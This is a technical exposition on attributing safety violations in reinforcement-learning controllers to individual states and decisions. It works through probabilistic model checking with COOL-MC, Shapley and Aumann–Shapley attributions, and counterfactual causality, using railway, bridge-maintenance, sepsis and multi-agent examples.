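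Suppose the railway controller randomises. At s1, it sends the train to s2 or s3 with probability 0.5 each. It sets s2 to the unfinished line with probability 0.2, and s3 with probability 0.1. Then x(s2) = 0.2 and x(s3) = 0.1, so

x(s1) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15.

Most applications of COOL-MC use policies that always take the same action in a given state, but *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) deals with policies that randomise.

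This procedure only calls the network as a function, so the network's size hardly matters. The bottleneck for COOL-MC is the size of the environment model. Proving that a network never picks an unsafe action anywhere in a region of inputs is much harder. Marzari and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time.

### Tools and model sizes

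Two case studies from 2026 report the size of the induced chain alongside that of the full model. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. The specification is that no bridge ever fails, and the policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records, and the policy doses fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

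| | Bridge maintenance | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 156,579 states, 50,915,203 transitions | 717 states, 112,821 transitions |
| Induced chain | 27,856 states, 227,468 transitions | 717 states, 35,045 transitions |
| Result for the trained policy | a bridge fails with probability 0.0355 | the patient survives with probability 0.8751 |
| Best result of any policy | 0 | 0.8751 |

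In the bridge study, the chain has less than a fifth of the full model's states and about 1/220 of its transitions. Building and checking it took 51 seconds in a container with 16 GB of memory. The model's transition probabilities are artificial, so the 0.0355 can't be applied to real bridges. The sepsis policy reaches all 717 states, so its chain is smaller than the full model only because it leaves out the actions the policy doesn't take.

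In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small networks directly and then checked the resulting policies with COOL-MC. The environments in the study have at most 16,496 states. COOL-MC still requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

One run in this newer study shows why a violation probability is not enough to find the faulty decisions. The network controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on low fuel. Its first version chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states examined, but met the requirement with probability 1 because its mistakes did not affect the outcome from the initial state. The language model then revised the weights using a list of misclassified states. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but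 the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The taxi model has 6,880 states, so at most about 110 wrong decisions remained, and some of them caused the failure. The model checker's feedback did not identify which ones, so the language model had to work that out from the environment's code, which it did in one round.

### States that the chain leaves out

The procedure that makes the induced chain small also removes the alternatives needed for attribution. For example, if a deterministic controller produces the run s1, s2, ✗, the induced chain contains neither s3 nor the destination.

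Evaluating a coalition requires every state that the train could reach if it could take any available action in the coalition's states. For {s2}, this adds only the destination. For {s1}, it adds s3 and the controller's action there, so the engineer has to query the network in a state that the train never visits in operation. The full coalition allows any action in any state, so it requires every reachable state of the original model. For the bridges, an exact calculation for all coalitions would therefore involve up to 50.9 million transitions instead of 227,468.

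As a compromise, the engineer can let only the states in the induced chain be players. The engineer then adds all actions in those states, but only the trained action in each newly reached state. This keeps the model smaller but can change the scores. Suppose the deterministic controller would also send a train from s3 onto the unfinished line. If s3 is not a player, s2 scores 1 and s1 scores 0, the same as when s3 was declared adversarial in the previous section. Making s3 a player gives s1 a positive score.

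The network's action in a newly reached state may be close to arbitrary, because training may have included few or no visits to that state. It is still the right action to use when predicting the effect of a repair at s1, because it is the action the controller would take after that repair.

### The policy-following value function

Let π be the trained policy and φ the specification. The policy-following value of a coalition C is

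v_π(C) = max Pr_σ(φ),

where Pr_σ(φ) is the probability that φ holds under policy σ, and the maximum runs over all policies σ that agree with π in every state outside C. The adversarial value function from the previous sections, extended to probabilities, is

v_adv(C) = max min Pr(φ),

where the maximum runs over the choices in C and the minimum over the choices in all other states.

Computing v_π(C) is the easier of the two tasks. One deletes every action except the trained one in each state outside C, then uses a model checker to compute the highest probability of success in the remaining MDP. Only one decision-maker is left, so there is no game to solve. The remaining MDP corresponds to what Gross, Jansen and colleagues call a permissive policy, which allows several actions in some states, and their tool already computes bounds for such policies.

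The value v_π of the empty coalition is the trained policy's success probability, and that of the full coalition is the highest success probability any policy can achieve. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the two, which is the violation probability that better decisions could have avoided. In the bridge study, some policy never lets a bridge fail, so this total is the trained policy's entire violation probability, 0.0355.

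In the sepsis study, the two value functions give very different scores. The trained policy achieves the highest possible survival probability, so all policy-following scores are 0. About one patient in eight still dies in the model, but these deaths are due to chance, not the policy's decisions. The adversarial scores add up to the difference in survival probability between the best and worst policies. Gross computed a survival probability of 0.633 for the worst policy, so the sum is about 0.242. The adversarial scores would be the same for every trained policy, because v_adv doesn't depend on π.

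### The railway with a randomising controller

For the controller with an accident probability of 0.15, a coalition containing s1 can choose the better route, and one containing s2 or s3 can always set that switch to the destination.

| Coalition | Adversarial value | Policy-following value | How the policy-following value arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0.85 | the trained controller |
| {s1} | 0 | 0.90 | always send the train to s3 |
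| {s2} | 0 | 0.95 | accidents happen only at s3: 0.5 · 0.1 |
| {s3} | 0 | 0.90 | accidents happen only at s2: 0.5 · 0.2 |
| any two | 1 | 1 | a safe route is available |
| all three | 1 | 1 | a safe route is available |

With the same three-player weights as before, the scores are

- s1: 1/3 · 0.05 + 1/6 · 0.05 + 1/6 · 0.10 ≈ 0.042
- s2: 1/3 · 0.10 + 1/6 · 0.10 + 1/6 · 0.10 ≈ 0.067
- s3: 1/3 · 0.05 + 1/6 · 0.10 + 1/6 · 0.05 ≈ 0.042

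No switch adds anything to a coalition of the other two. The three scores sum to 0.15, whereas the adversarial scores are 1/3 each.

Counting where accidents happen would instead assign 0.10 of the accident probability to s2, 0.05 to s3 and nothing to s1. The Shapley values assign part of the risk to s1 because it sends half of the trains to the more dangerous switch. Switches s1 and s3 receive equal shares because correcting either one alone reduces the accident probability by 0.05.

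Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rate decisions in another way that also covers states the policy never reaches. They define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the controller takes it and then acts as safely as possible. A state is *safe* if the risk of every action is within a chosen threshold, *critical* if this holds for only some actions, *dangerous* if it holds for none, and *unsafe* if the violation has already happened. With a threshold of 0, s2 and s3 are critical but s1 is safe, because the definition assumes that the next switch on either route is set perfectly. The classification is useful for blocking bad actions, its intended purpose. It can't replace the policy-following score, because the trained controller does not set the later switches perfectly. Discarding s1 as harmless would overlook a decision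 that can reduce the accident probability by a third.

### Back to the single observed accident

The policy-following function also settles the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic scores for the run s1, s2, ✗. The two versions differ only in the value of the coalition {s1}. For a deterministic controller that produced this run, that value depends on the trained setting of s3:

- If the controller is safe at s3, {s1} succeeds by sending the train there. All values then match the optimistic version, and the scores of s1, s2 and s3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.
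- If the controller is unsafe at s3, {s1} fails. All values then match the pessimistic version, and the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

This is a derivation on the example, not a published theorem, and the exact match depends on there being only one unvisited switch. Part of it carries over to other models without chance. In unvisited states, the trained decisions are no worse than the pessimistic version assumes and no better than the optimistic version assumes, so every coalition's policy-following value lies between its pessimistic and optimistic values.

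It can differ from both the optimistic and the pessimistic version at once. Suppose the failing run passes a switch, r, between s1 and s2, and r could have sent the train to another switch, s4. If the controller is safe at s3 and unsafe at s4, then s1 can avert the accident on its own and r cannot. Under the optimistic version, each of them can avert it on its own, and under the pessimistic version neither can.

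An unvisited switch now has a positive score only if the controller would make a mistake there. This removes the main objection to the pessimistic version, that it can give a positive score to a correctly set switch, but the engineer needs access to the controller as well as the accident log.

### Choosing the players

Scoring states is equivalent to scoring decisions only if the model's states match what the controller can distinguish. But two states may give the network the same input because a sensor doesn't record the difference. Marzari and colleagues also describe how verifiers combine the environment with an automaton that tracks the specification, so one situation can appear as several states with different histories. A network that doesn't receive the history as input must act the same way in all these copies. If the coalition could choose a different action in each copy, it would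 receive credit for using information that the controller lacks. The copies should therefore form one player with one shared choice. This makes v_π harder to compute, because the best action can no longer be found for each state separately.

A single decision can also have several parts. In the bridge model, each action assigns one of four treatments to each of the three bridges, so the engineer cannot tell from a state's score which bridge's treatment mattered. The engineer could make each bridge's treatment a separate player, but the treatments share a budget, and changing one may make the combined action unaffordable. The definition therefore needs a rule for that case.

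When a network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, the tool COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. A high score for such a state therefore depends on both the network and this rule, and could change if the order were reversed.

States in which something other than the controller acts should not be players. Suppose another operator acts in s3, and this operator's mistakes cause an accident there with probability 0.1. Only s1 and s2 can then join a coalition. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.10, which still add up to 0.15 because the controller can avoid s3 altogether. If it could not, part of the risk would remain in v_π(N) and would not be attributed to any player.

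Blocks of states are more practical players in large models, where single-state scores can be tiny. If the 27,856 states in the bridge chain share at most 0.0355, the average score is at most 0.0000013. In the language-model study, Gross allowed for a numerical error of 0.0001 in Storm's results. The actual error may be much smaller, but differences between typical single-state scores could still be unreliable. A block for each bridge's poor conditions, for example, would have a score large enough to measure.

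### How merging states misplaces blame

A physical controller usually has continuous inputs such as speed or position, but COOL-MC needs finitely many states, so the modeller merges each group of similar inputs into one state. Merging removes the distinction between these inputs, whereas states put into the same block remain separate in the model.

Suppose an engineer merges s2 and s3 into one state called "second switch". In recorded runs of the trained controller, 15% of the trains that pass the second switch have an accident, so the merged state has an accident probability of 15%. Both settings of s1 now lead to the same state, so s1 has no influence.

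| Set-up | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate players | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| s3 belongs to the environment | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| s2 and s3 form one block | 0.025 | 0.125 (together) | |
| s2 and s3 merged into one state | 0 | 0.15 (together) | |

All four models predict the same accident probability for the trained controller, so comparing this prediction with real data would not reveal that the merged model no longer captures the influence of s1.

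With a deterministic controller, the merged model can even omit the accident. If the network sets s2 to the unfinished line and s3 to the destination, it appears safe when the modeller uses s3 as the representative input. Using s2 instead gives the merged state the full blame, although s1 could have averted the accident on its own.

The sepsis model merges patients in this way, grouping them into 716 clusters and giving the network the average values of 47 features for each cluster. Gross acknowledges that this loses clinical detail. A cluster's score reflects the dose the network chooses for an average patient, but the network might choose another dose for a patient near the cluster's edge. Querying the network at several points in each cluster before merging would show whether its decision is uniform there.

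The bridge study offers a way to test how much detail the policy itself needs. Gross replaced the ten possible condition ratings of bridge 1 with three coarse ones in the network's input but kept the environment model unchanged. The failure probability changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. When Gross instead altered the input so that it always indicated the last four years of the 20-year period, the failure probability rose to 0.0754. The policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of the period, since later failures do not count. A model that merged all years would mix these late decisions with earlier ones, and a ranking based on it could not show that the fault lies in the final years. Even for bridge 1, the small change in the total failure probability does not guarantee that the scores of individual states would stay about the same after merging.

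Some abstractions avoid missing violations by allowing every behaviour of the original system and possibly more. Marzari and colleagues describe such conservative methods for continuous systems. These methods are sound for proving safety, but using them to rank states or decisions may assign blame for accidents that are possible only in the abstraction.

### Fixed substitute actions and negative scores

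Scores based on v_π cannot be negative, because a state that joins the coalition may keep its trained decision, so joining never lowers the best achievable probability. This no longer holds if a coalition must play a fixed substitute action instead of the best one. Fixed substitutes need no optimisation, which is why some test-based methods replace decisions with a default action.

Suppose the substitutes are "send the train to s2" at s1 and "destination" at s2 and s3. Adding s1 to the empty coalition lowers the success probability from 0.85 to 0.80, because all trains now pass the more dangerous switch. If s3 is already in the coalition, adding s1 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80. Adding s1 raises the probability only when the coalition contains s2 alone, from 0.95 to 1. The resulting scores are −0.025 for s1, 0.15 for s2 and 0.025 for s3, which again add up to 0.15.

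The negative score means that the trained decision at s1 is better, on average over the joining orders, than the substitute chosen for it, not that the decision is good. With "send the train to s3" as the substitute, the score of s1 would be positive again.

Gross replaced actions in this way in the bridge model, for all states at once, by turning every minor repair into a major one. This affected 37 of the 63 possible joint actions. A major repair does more for a bridge but costs twice as much, and the probability of ever using up the budget rose from 0.00000117 to 0.000022. Whether a substitute is an improvement therefore depends on the specification as well as the action.

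An earlier version of the controller can also supply the substitute decisions. Each coalition then describes a hybrid controller that uses the old decisions in some states and the new ones in the others. The scores add up to the difference in success probability between the two versions. Negative scores identify the states where retraining helped, even if the controller became worse overall.

### Stochastic games

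If the environment contains an opponent or another operator whose behaviour nobody can estimate, a policy-following value function has no decision to use in the states that agent controls. The survey by Baier and colleagues extends forward importance to games that combine such opponents with chance. Unsat always controls the opponent's states, and the players are only the states that Sat could control. The value of a coalition is the highest probability of success that Sat can guarantee when Unsat also controls the players outside the coalition.

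The sticking mechanism from the first section shows the effect of chance. It lets one in ten trains bound for s3 roll on to s2. All three switches are players.

| Coalition | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| ∅, {s1}, {s3} | 0 |
| {s2} | 0.1 |
| {s1, s3} | 0.9 |
| {s1, s2}, {s2, s3}, all three | 1 |

Unsat can no longer bypass s2 with certainty, so s2 alone now makes some difference. The scores change from 1/3 each to 0.3 for s1, 0.4 for s2 and 0.3 for s3.

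An engineer can combine the two approaches by using the trained policy at the controller's own states outside the coalition and keeping the opponent's states hostile. The scores then measure how much the guarantee against the worst opponent would improve with better decisions. This takes more computation than v_π because every coalition again requires solving a game.

### Attribution to the parameters of a Markov chain

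All scores so far assume that a coalition either controls a decision or doesn't. Retraining a randomising controller may instead shift many probabilities slightly. *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) attributes the resulting change in a property to the individual probabilities. It starts from a *parametric Markov chain*, whose transition probabilities are formulas containing parameters.

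For the railway, let p be the probability of going from s1 to s2, and let a and b be the accident probabilities at s2 and s3. The probability of an accident is

f(p, a, b) = p · a + (1 − p) · b.

Suppose an earlier version of the controller had p = 0.2 and a = b = 0.1, so its accident probability was 0.10. The current version has p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so its accident probability is 0.15. We want to know how much of the 0.05 increase is due to each parameter.

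The *Aumann–Shapley* attribution moves all parameters from their old values to their new ones at the same time, along a straight line. At each point on the way, it measures how strongly f reacts to each parameter and adds up these effects. If the parameters change from x to x′, parameter i receives

AS_i = (x′_i − x_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x + t(x′ − x)) dt.

In the example, the derivative of f with respect to p is a − b, which grows from 0 to 0.1 along the line and averages 0.05. Since p changes by 0.3, its contribution is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The derivative with respect to a is p, which averages 0.35, and a changes by 0.1, so its contribution is 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. The contribution of b is 0 because b did not change. Most of the increase therefore comes from worse decisions at s2, and the rest from sending more trains there.

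The *Shapley–Shubik* attribution changes the parameters one at a time and averages the effect of each change over all orders. This is the ordinary Shapley value with the old values as the baseline. It gives the same result here, but the two can differ. Baier, Funke and Majumdar illustrate this with a procedure that simulates a die by tossing three coins that land heads with probabilities x, y and z. When x rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and y falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the probability of rolling a one drops from 1/6 to 3/28.

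| Parameter | Aumann–Shapley | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| x | +0.0583 | +0.0595 |
| y | −0.1178 | −0.1190 |
| z | 0 | 0 |

The change in x made a one more likely, but the change in y outweighed it. In both columns, the shares add up to the total change of about −0.0595.

Baier and colleagues recommend choosing the method based on how the parameters can actually change. The straight-line method is unrealistic if the parameters can't all change together, and the one-at-a-time method is unrealistic if a parameter can't make its full change in one step. For two deterministic controllers, the straight line would pass through randomised controllers that nobody intends to use, so it is more natural to compare controllers that combine some old decisions with some new ones.

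Aumann–Shapley shares have an advantage when an engineer wants to group parameters. If several parameters move together as one, the share of the combined parameter is exactly the sum of their separate shares. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property. In the railway, the Shapley values of s2 and s3 add up to about 0.108 when the two are separate players, but their value as a block is 0.125.

The paper's main theorem is that an algorithm can decide whether a parameter's share reaches a given rational threshold. This is not obvious, because the integral can contain logarithms, and a numerical approximation alone might never settle whether the share equals the threshold or lies just below it. The proof applies to properties that are ratios of polynomials in the parameters, including the probability that a run satisfies a temporal-logic specification. These formulas can become very large, and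 some chains with k parameters and only k + 3 states lead to polynomials with 2ᵏ terms. According to the paper, numerical integration should be good enough in practice.

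## Counterfactual and causal measures of responsibility

A Shapley value averages a state's influence over many coalitions. An engineer can also start from the run that failed and work out what would have happened if one or a few decisions had been different. This causal approach often uses the same games as the Shapley value but can rank states differently. If the environment is random, it also requires information beyond the transition probabilities.

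### The but-for test

A decision is a *but-for cause* of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. In the run s1, s2, ✗, a deterministic controller sends a train from s2 onto the unfinished line, and it would do the same from s3. The decision at s2 is a but-for cause because the other setting would have brought the train to its destination. The decision at s1 is not, because the train would have had an accident after s3 instead. If the controller were safe at s3, both decisions would be but-for causes.

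The but-for test fails when two decisions each suffice for the violation. Suppose a train must never pass a red signal, and the controller fails to brake at two red signals in a row. If it had braked at only one, the train would still have passed the other. Neither decision is a but-for cause of the violation, although both were wrong and nothing else contributed.

One can also apply the but-for test to sets. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) gives a version in which a but-for cause is a minimal set of variables that could have avoided the effect by taking other values. The two braking decisions together form such a set. This identifies what went wrong, but it still doesn't determine the responsibility of either decision alone.

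### Testing a cause under a changed background

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing changes to the background. They describe a situation with *structural equations*. External variables represent the circumstances, and a function computes each internal variable from the external variables and earlier internal ones. An *intervention* sets an internal variable to a chosen value and ignores its function, while the variables that depend on it still follow theirs. The survey by Baier and colleagues lists three conditions for a cause:

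1. The candidate cause and the effect both occurred.
2. The effect depends counterfactually on the cause.
3. The cause is minimal, so no part of it meets the first two conditions.

The repair is in the second condition, which has several versions. In a simple version that verification papers often use, a decision is a cause if one can change some set of other decisions without removing the violation, and changing this decision as well then removes it. In the signal example, if the train brakes only at the second signal, the violation remains because the train still passes the first red signal. If it also brakes at the first signal, the violation disappears, so the first decision is a cause. The same argument with the signals swapped shows that the second decision is also a cause.

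Changing the background can also produce causes that seem odd. Suppose again that the railway controller is unsafe at both s2 and s3. If only s1 is changed, the accident still happens, but after s3, and changing s3 as well prevents it. The setting of s3 therefore counts as a cause of an accident at s2, although the train never reached s3. The pessimistic Shapley value has the same problem, since it also gives s3 a positive score.

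Versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition differ mainly in this condition. Halpern's modified version of 2015 lets one hold background variables fixed only at their actual values. The two braking decisions are then a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

### The degree of responsibility

Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman quantified this kind of cause to find which states matter for a specification that a system satisfies. Earlier *coverage* methods changed one state at a time and checked whether the specification still held, so when either of two states was enough to satisfy it, both appeared irrelevant.

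As Mascle and colleagues describe the definition, it concerns an atomic proposition p, a basic statement that is true or false in each state. A state s is a cause if there is a set T of other states with two properties. Swapping the truth value of p in all states of T leaves the specification true, and swapping it in s as well makes the specification false. The *degree of responsibility* of s is

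dr(s) = 1 / (|T| + 1),

where T is the smallest such set. The denominator is the size of the smallest critical set that includes s. States that are not causes have degree 0.

For example, suppose a train must announce its arrival at least once, and the proposition "announcement" is true in two states on its route. Removing one announcement leaves the specification true, so neither state counts as relevant in a coverage check. Removing both makes it false, so each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If there were only one announcement, its state would have degree 1, and if there were ten, each state would have degree 1/10.

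Beer, Ben-David and colleagues applied counterfactual causality to counterexamples in 2012. According to the survey by Baier and colleagues, each candidate cause pairs a state on the failing run with a proposition. A pair is a cause if flipping the proposition's truth value in that state repairs the run, either alone or after flipping other pairs that don't repair it by themselves. Suppose every request must receive a grant in the next step, and a run has a request at the first step but no grant at the second. Changing "request" to false at the first step or "grant" to true at the second repairs the run, so both pairs are causes. They show an engineer which two places in a long log matter for this violation.

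These changes affect truth values rather than choices. For the run s1, s2, ✗ and the specification "no accident ever happens", the only useful flip is to declare ✗ accident-free. The final state is therefore the only cause, and neither switch receives any responsibility. Parreaux and colleagues point out that flipping propositions suits complex specifications but gives no insight into plain safety and reachability. They also note that a flip amounts to changing the system, so the repaired run may be one the real system cannot produce.

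### Changing choices instead of truth values

Baier, Klatt and colleagues describe a variant for finding responsible decisions, which keeps the formula but replaces the critical sets with the switching pairs used for the Shapley value. The score of s is 1 / (|C| + 1), where C is the smallest coalition that fails without s and succeeds with it.

In the pessimistic version of the railway accident, state s2 can avert the accident alone, so its smallest coalition is empty and it scores 1. Without s2, states s1 and s3 can avert the accident only together, so each scores 1/2.

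| Version | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pessimistic | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pessimistic scores add up to 2. Like Banzhaf values, they are not shares of a fixed total. In all three versions they rank the switches in the same order as the Shapley values, but this agreement does not carry over to larger models.

### Smallest sets or all sets

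Baier, Klatt and colleagues object that the smallest-set score ignores how many switching pairs a state has. A state with a single switching pair of size three scores higher than one with hundreds of pairs of size four. For example, take the variant of the railway in which five switches, t1 to t5, replace s3. State s1 makes the difference for 31 coalitions, namely those that lack s2 and contain at least one of the five new switches, while t1 makes the difference only when it joins {s1}. Both score 1/2, but their Shapley values are about 0.357 and 0.024.

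Smallest-set scores do have an advantage in the same example. Replacing s3 with five switches changed the Shapley values of s1 and s2, but their smallest-set scores stay at 1/2 and 1. These scores would change if the new switches were in series. If a train on the route through s3 had to pass two switches that must both be set correctly, s1 would need both and would score only 1/3.

The smallest-set score also shows how large a repair must be if it depends on a given state. A score of 1/k for state s means that the smallest set of states that secures the specification with s but not without it has k members. Mascle and colleagues therefore note that a high degree of responsibility points to a small change with a large effect. In their server example with a backup, the shared smallest-set score of 1/3 correctly indicates that a repair must control three states, which the Shapley values do not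 show.

An engineer looking for the repair that takes the least work therefore has reason to start with the smallest sets. If the engineer doesn't know which other repairs will succeed, the number of switching pairs matters more, because repairing a state with many of them helps in many situations. In either case, the value function should match the intended repair. With pessimistic values, a successful set works whatever the controller does in unvisited states. With policy-following values, a successful set may be smaller, and it works if the rest of the trained controller stays unchanged.

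Probabilities cause a further difficulty for smallest sets, because "succeeds" must have a yes-or-no answer. For the randomising controller with an accident probability of 0.15, the engineer has to choose a required probability of success. The policy-following values from the previous section then give these scores:

| Required probability of success | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
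| at least 0.95 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the middle requirement distinguishes s2 from the other switches. The Shapley values need no threshold and give s2 the highest score.

### Causes defined by the nearest runs

Another approach goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analysed "if C had not happened, E would not have happened" in terms of possible worlds. On their account, the sentence is true if E is absent from the worlds that lack C and are otherwise most similar to the actual one. Parreaux and colleagues treat runs as worlds and measure similarity with a distance function. To check whether visiting a set of states C caused a run to have the effect E, one proceeds as follows:

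1. Collect all runs that avoid C. There must be at least one.
2. Among these, keep the runs with the smallest distance to the actual run.
3. Call C a cause if none of the remaining runs has the effect.

The three steps above check a given candidate cause by comparing the run with the nearest runs that avoid that cause, whether or not those runs fail. Parreaux and colleagues build on 2006 work by Groce and colleagues, who instead produced candidate causes by searching for the nearest run that avoids the failure and using the differences as an explanation.

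Parreaux and colleagues study three distances between runs. Under the *prefix* distance, runs are closer the longer they agree at the start. The *Hamming* distance counts the positions where their labels differ. The *Levenshtein* distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of labels into the other, which suits runs that differ by a few extra or missing actions.

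The choice of distance can change whether passing through s2 counts as a cause of the accident. Suppose that each label records whether the train turned left or right, and that the accident happened after two left turns, through s2. At s3, a left turn leads to the destination and a right turn leads to the unfinished line.

| Run that avoids s2 | Outcome | Turns that differ | First turn that differs |
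|---|---|---|---|
| right, left | destination | 1 | first |
| right, right | accident | 2 | first |

Under the Hamming distance, the nearest alternative run is (right, left), which ends safely, so passing through s2 was a cause. Under the prefix distance, both alternatives are equally near because they diverge from the actual run at the first turn. One of them ends in an accident, so passing through s2 was not a cause. If the two tracks out of s3 swapped sides, passing through s2 would not be a cause under the Hamming distance either.

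Each verdict depends on an assumption about what stays the same in the counterfactual. The Hamming distance keeps the later turn, as if the controller followed a fixed list of turns. A trained policy reacts to the state, so keeping its decision in each state is more natural than keeping its sequence of actions. Parreaux and colleagues leave the question of which distance suits which situation to future experiments.

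They also define distances between strategies, which fit policies better. The simplest counts the states where two strategies differ. An *explanation* of a losing strategy is a set of states where changing the decision in every state of the set, and nowhere else, can produce a winning strategy. For the railway controller that is unsafe at s2 and s3, {s2} is an explanation and so is {s1, s3}. The set {s1, s2} is not, because changing both decisions sends the train to s3. It does succeed as a coalition, because the decision at s1 can stay as trained.

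The smallest explanation is the repair that changes the fewest decisions, which can be hard to find. If the strategy has to reach a target against an opponent, deciding whether at most k changes can repair it is NP-complete.

The distance-based definition is also stricter than the but-for test when a decision has more than two options. The but-for test requires only that some other option would have avoided the effect, while the distance-based definition requires that all of the nearest alternatives would have avoided it.

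### Replaying a run with the same chance events

If the environment is random, changing a decision and simulating the run again mixes the effect of the change with new luck. A *structural causal model* of the decision process separates them. It writes each next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise variable that represents chance. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

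1. Infer from the observed run which values the noise variables must have had, or how likely each value is.
2. Change the decision.
3. Replay the run with the inferred noise.

The sticking mechanism at s1 lets one in ten trains bound for s3 roll on to s2. Suppose the controller is safe at s3 and unsafe at s2. In one accident, it tried to send the train to s3, but the mechanism stuck and the train went to s2. The noise is therefore known from the run. The other decision at s2 would certainly have averted the accident. The other decision at s1, sending the train to s2, would have made no difference. A new simulation with all decisions unchanged would end safely with probability 0.9, but the replay, in which the mechanism sticks again, ends in the same accident.

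In another accident, the controller deliberately sent the train to s2. We cannot tell from this run whether the mechanism would have stuck, so the probability that it would have stuck remains 0.1. A different decision at s1 would have averted the accident with probability 0.9. Both accidents follow the path s1, s2, ✗, but the decision at s1 mattered only in the second. A log for this kind of analysis must therefore record actions as well as states.

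### Why the probabilities do not settle the counterfactual

The transition probabilities do not determine the functions in a structural causal model. Suppose the controller can set s2 to the destination with either of two motors, A or B, and each works half the time. The controller uses motor A, which fails, and the train has an accident. Would motor B have worked? Here are two models in which the weather is cold or warm with equal probability:

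| Weather | Motor A | Motor B, first model | Motor B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | fails | fails | works |
| Warm | works | works | fails |

In both models, each motor works with probability 1/2. The failure of motor A shows that the weather was cold, so motor B would have succeeded with probability 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. If the two motors fail independently, that probability is 1/2. More runs cannot distinguish the models, because each run uses only one motor, but recording the temperature could.

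The gap can change how decisions rank. Suppose a train sent to s3 would have arrived safely with probability 0.9, whatever the weather. In the first model, a different decision at s1 could have averted the accident with probability 0.9, and a different choice of motor could not have averted it. In the second, a different choice of motor would have averted it with certainty, so the choice of motor ranks above the decision at s1.

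More generally, let action a succeed with probability p and action b with probability q. After a failure under a, the probability that b would have succeeded lies between

max(0, (q − p) / (1 − p)) and min(1, q / (1 − p)).

The lower limit comes from assuming that the two actions succeed together as often as possible, and the upper limit from assuming that they do so as rarely as possible. With p = q = 0.5, the limits are 0 and 1, but with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, they are 0.8 and 1. The data can therefore support a firm conclusion when one action is much better than the other.

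An engineer can replay a simulated run with the same random numbers and a different action, but unless the programmer modelled the physical cause of the failures, the replay shows only how the code uses those numbers. For example, one program may let both motors work when the random number is below 0.5, while another lets motor A work below 0.5 and motor B above it. Each motor works half the time in both programs, but they give opposite answers about whether motor B would have worked in a run where motor A failed.

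The policy-following scores avoid this problem because they compare probabilities of success before anything has happened, and the transition probabilities determine these completely. Methods that estimate a decision's effect from many fresh runs with mutated decisions avoid it too. Only statements about what would have happened in one particular run need the extra assumptions.

### Sequential decisions by several agents

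*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies actual causality to sequential decisions made by several agents with incomplete observations. It translates these decision processes into structural causal models, shows that some established definitions of a cause give counterintuitive results, and proposes a definition that accounts more fully for how agents' actions depend on each other. In simulations, the choice of definition changed how much responsibility the agents received.

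Their work is also relevant to the dispute about smallest sets. They argue that a score should reflect how many causes an agent takes part in, and whether the agent can manipulate its own score. The red signals illustrate the concern about manipulation. If a controller passes one red signal, that decision has degree 1. If it passes two, each decision has degree only 1/2, so a second mistake lowers the degree assigned to the first.

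*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2025) splits the effect of one changed action on the outcome into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. It uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents and a separate method to divide the second among the state variables. The paper demonstrates the approach in a grid world and a sepsis treatment simulator. In a hospital, this could separate the effect a changed dose has through the patient's physiology from the effect it has through later treatment decisions.

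Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assign responsibility to whole agents, whose strategies are fixed and may be random. Under their yes-or-no test, an agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome only when its own is included. They measure the degree of responsibility with a Shapley value, where a group's value is the probability of the bad outcome if the group keeps its strategies and all other agents do their best to prevent it.

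In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The cars collide only if neither stops.

| Cars that keep driving | Probability of a crash if the others brake |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| first | 0.6 |
| second | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The first car's score is 1/2 · (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 1/2 · (0.2 − 0.12) + 1/2 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the higher score because its brakes were more likely to work. The scores add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars could not have avoided.

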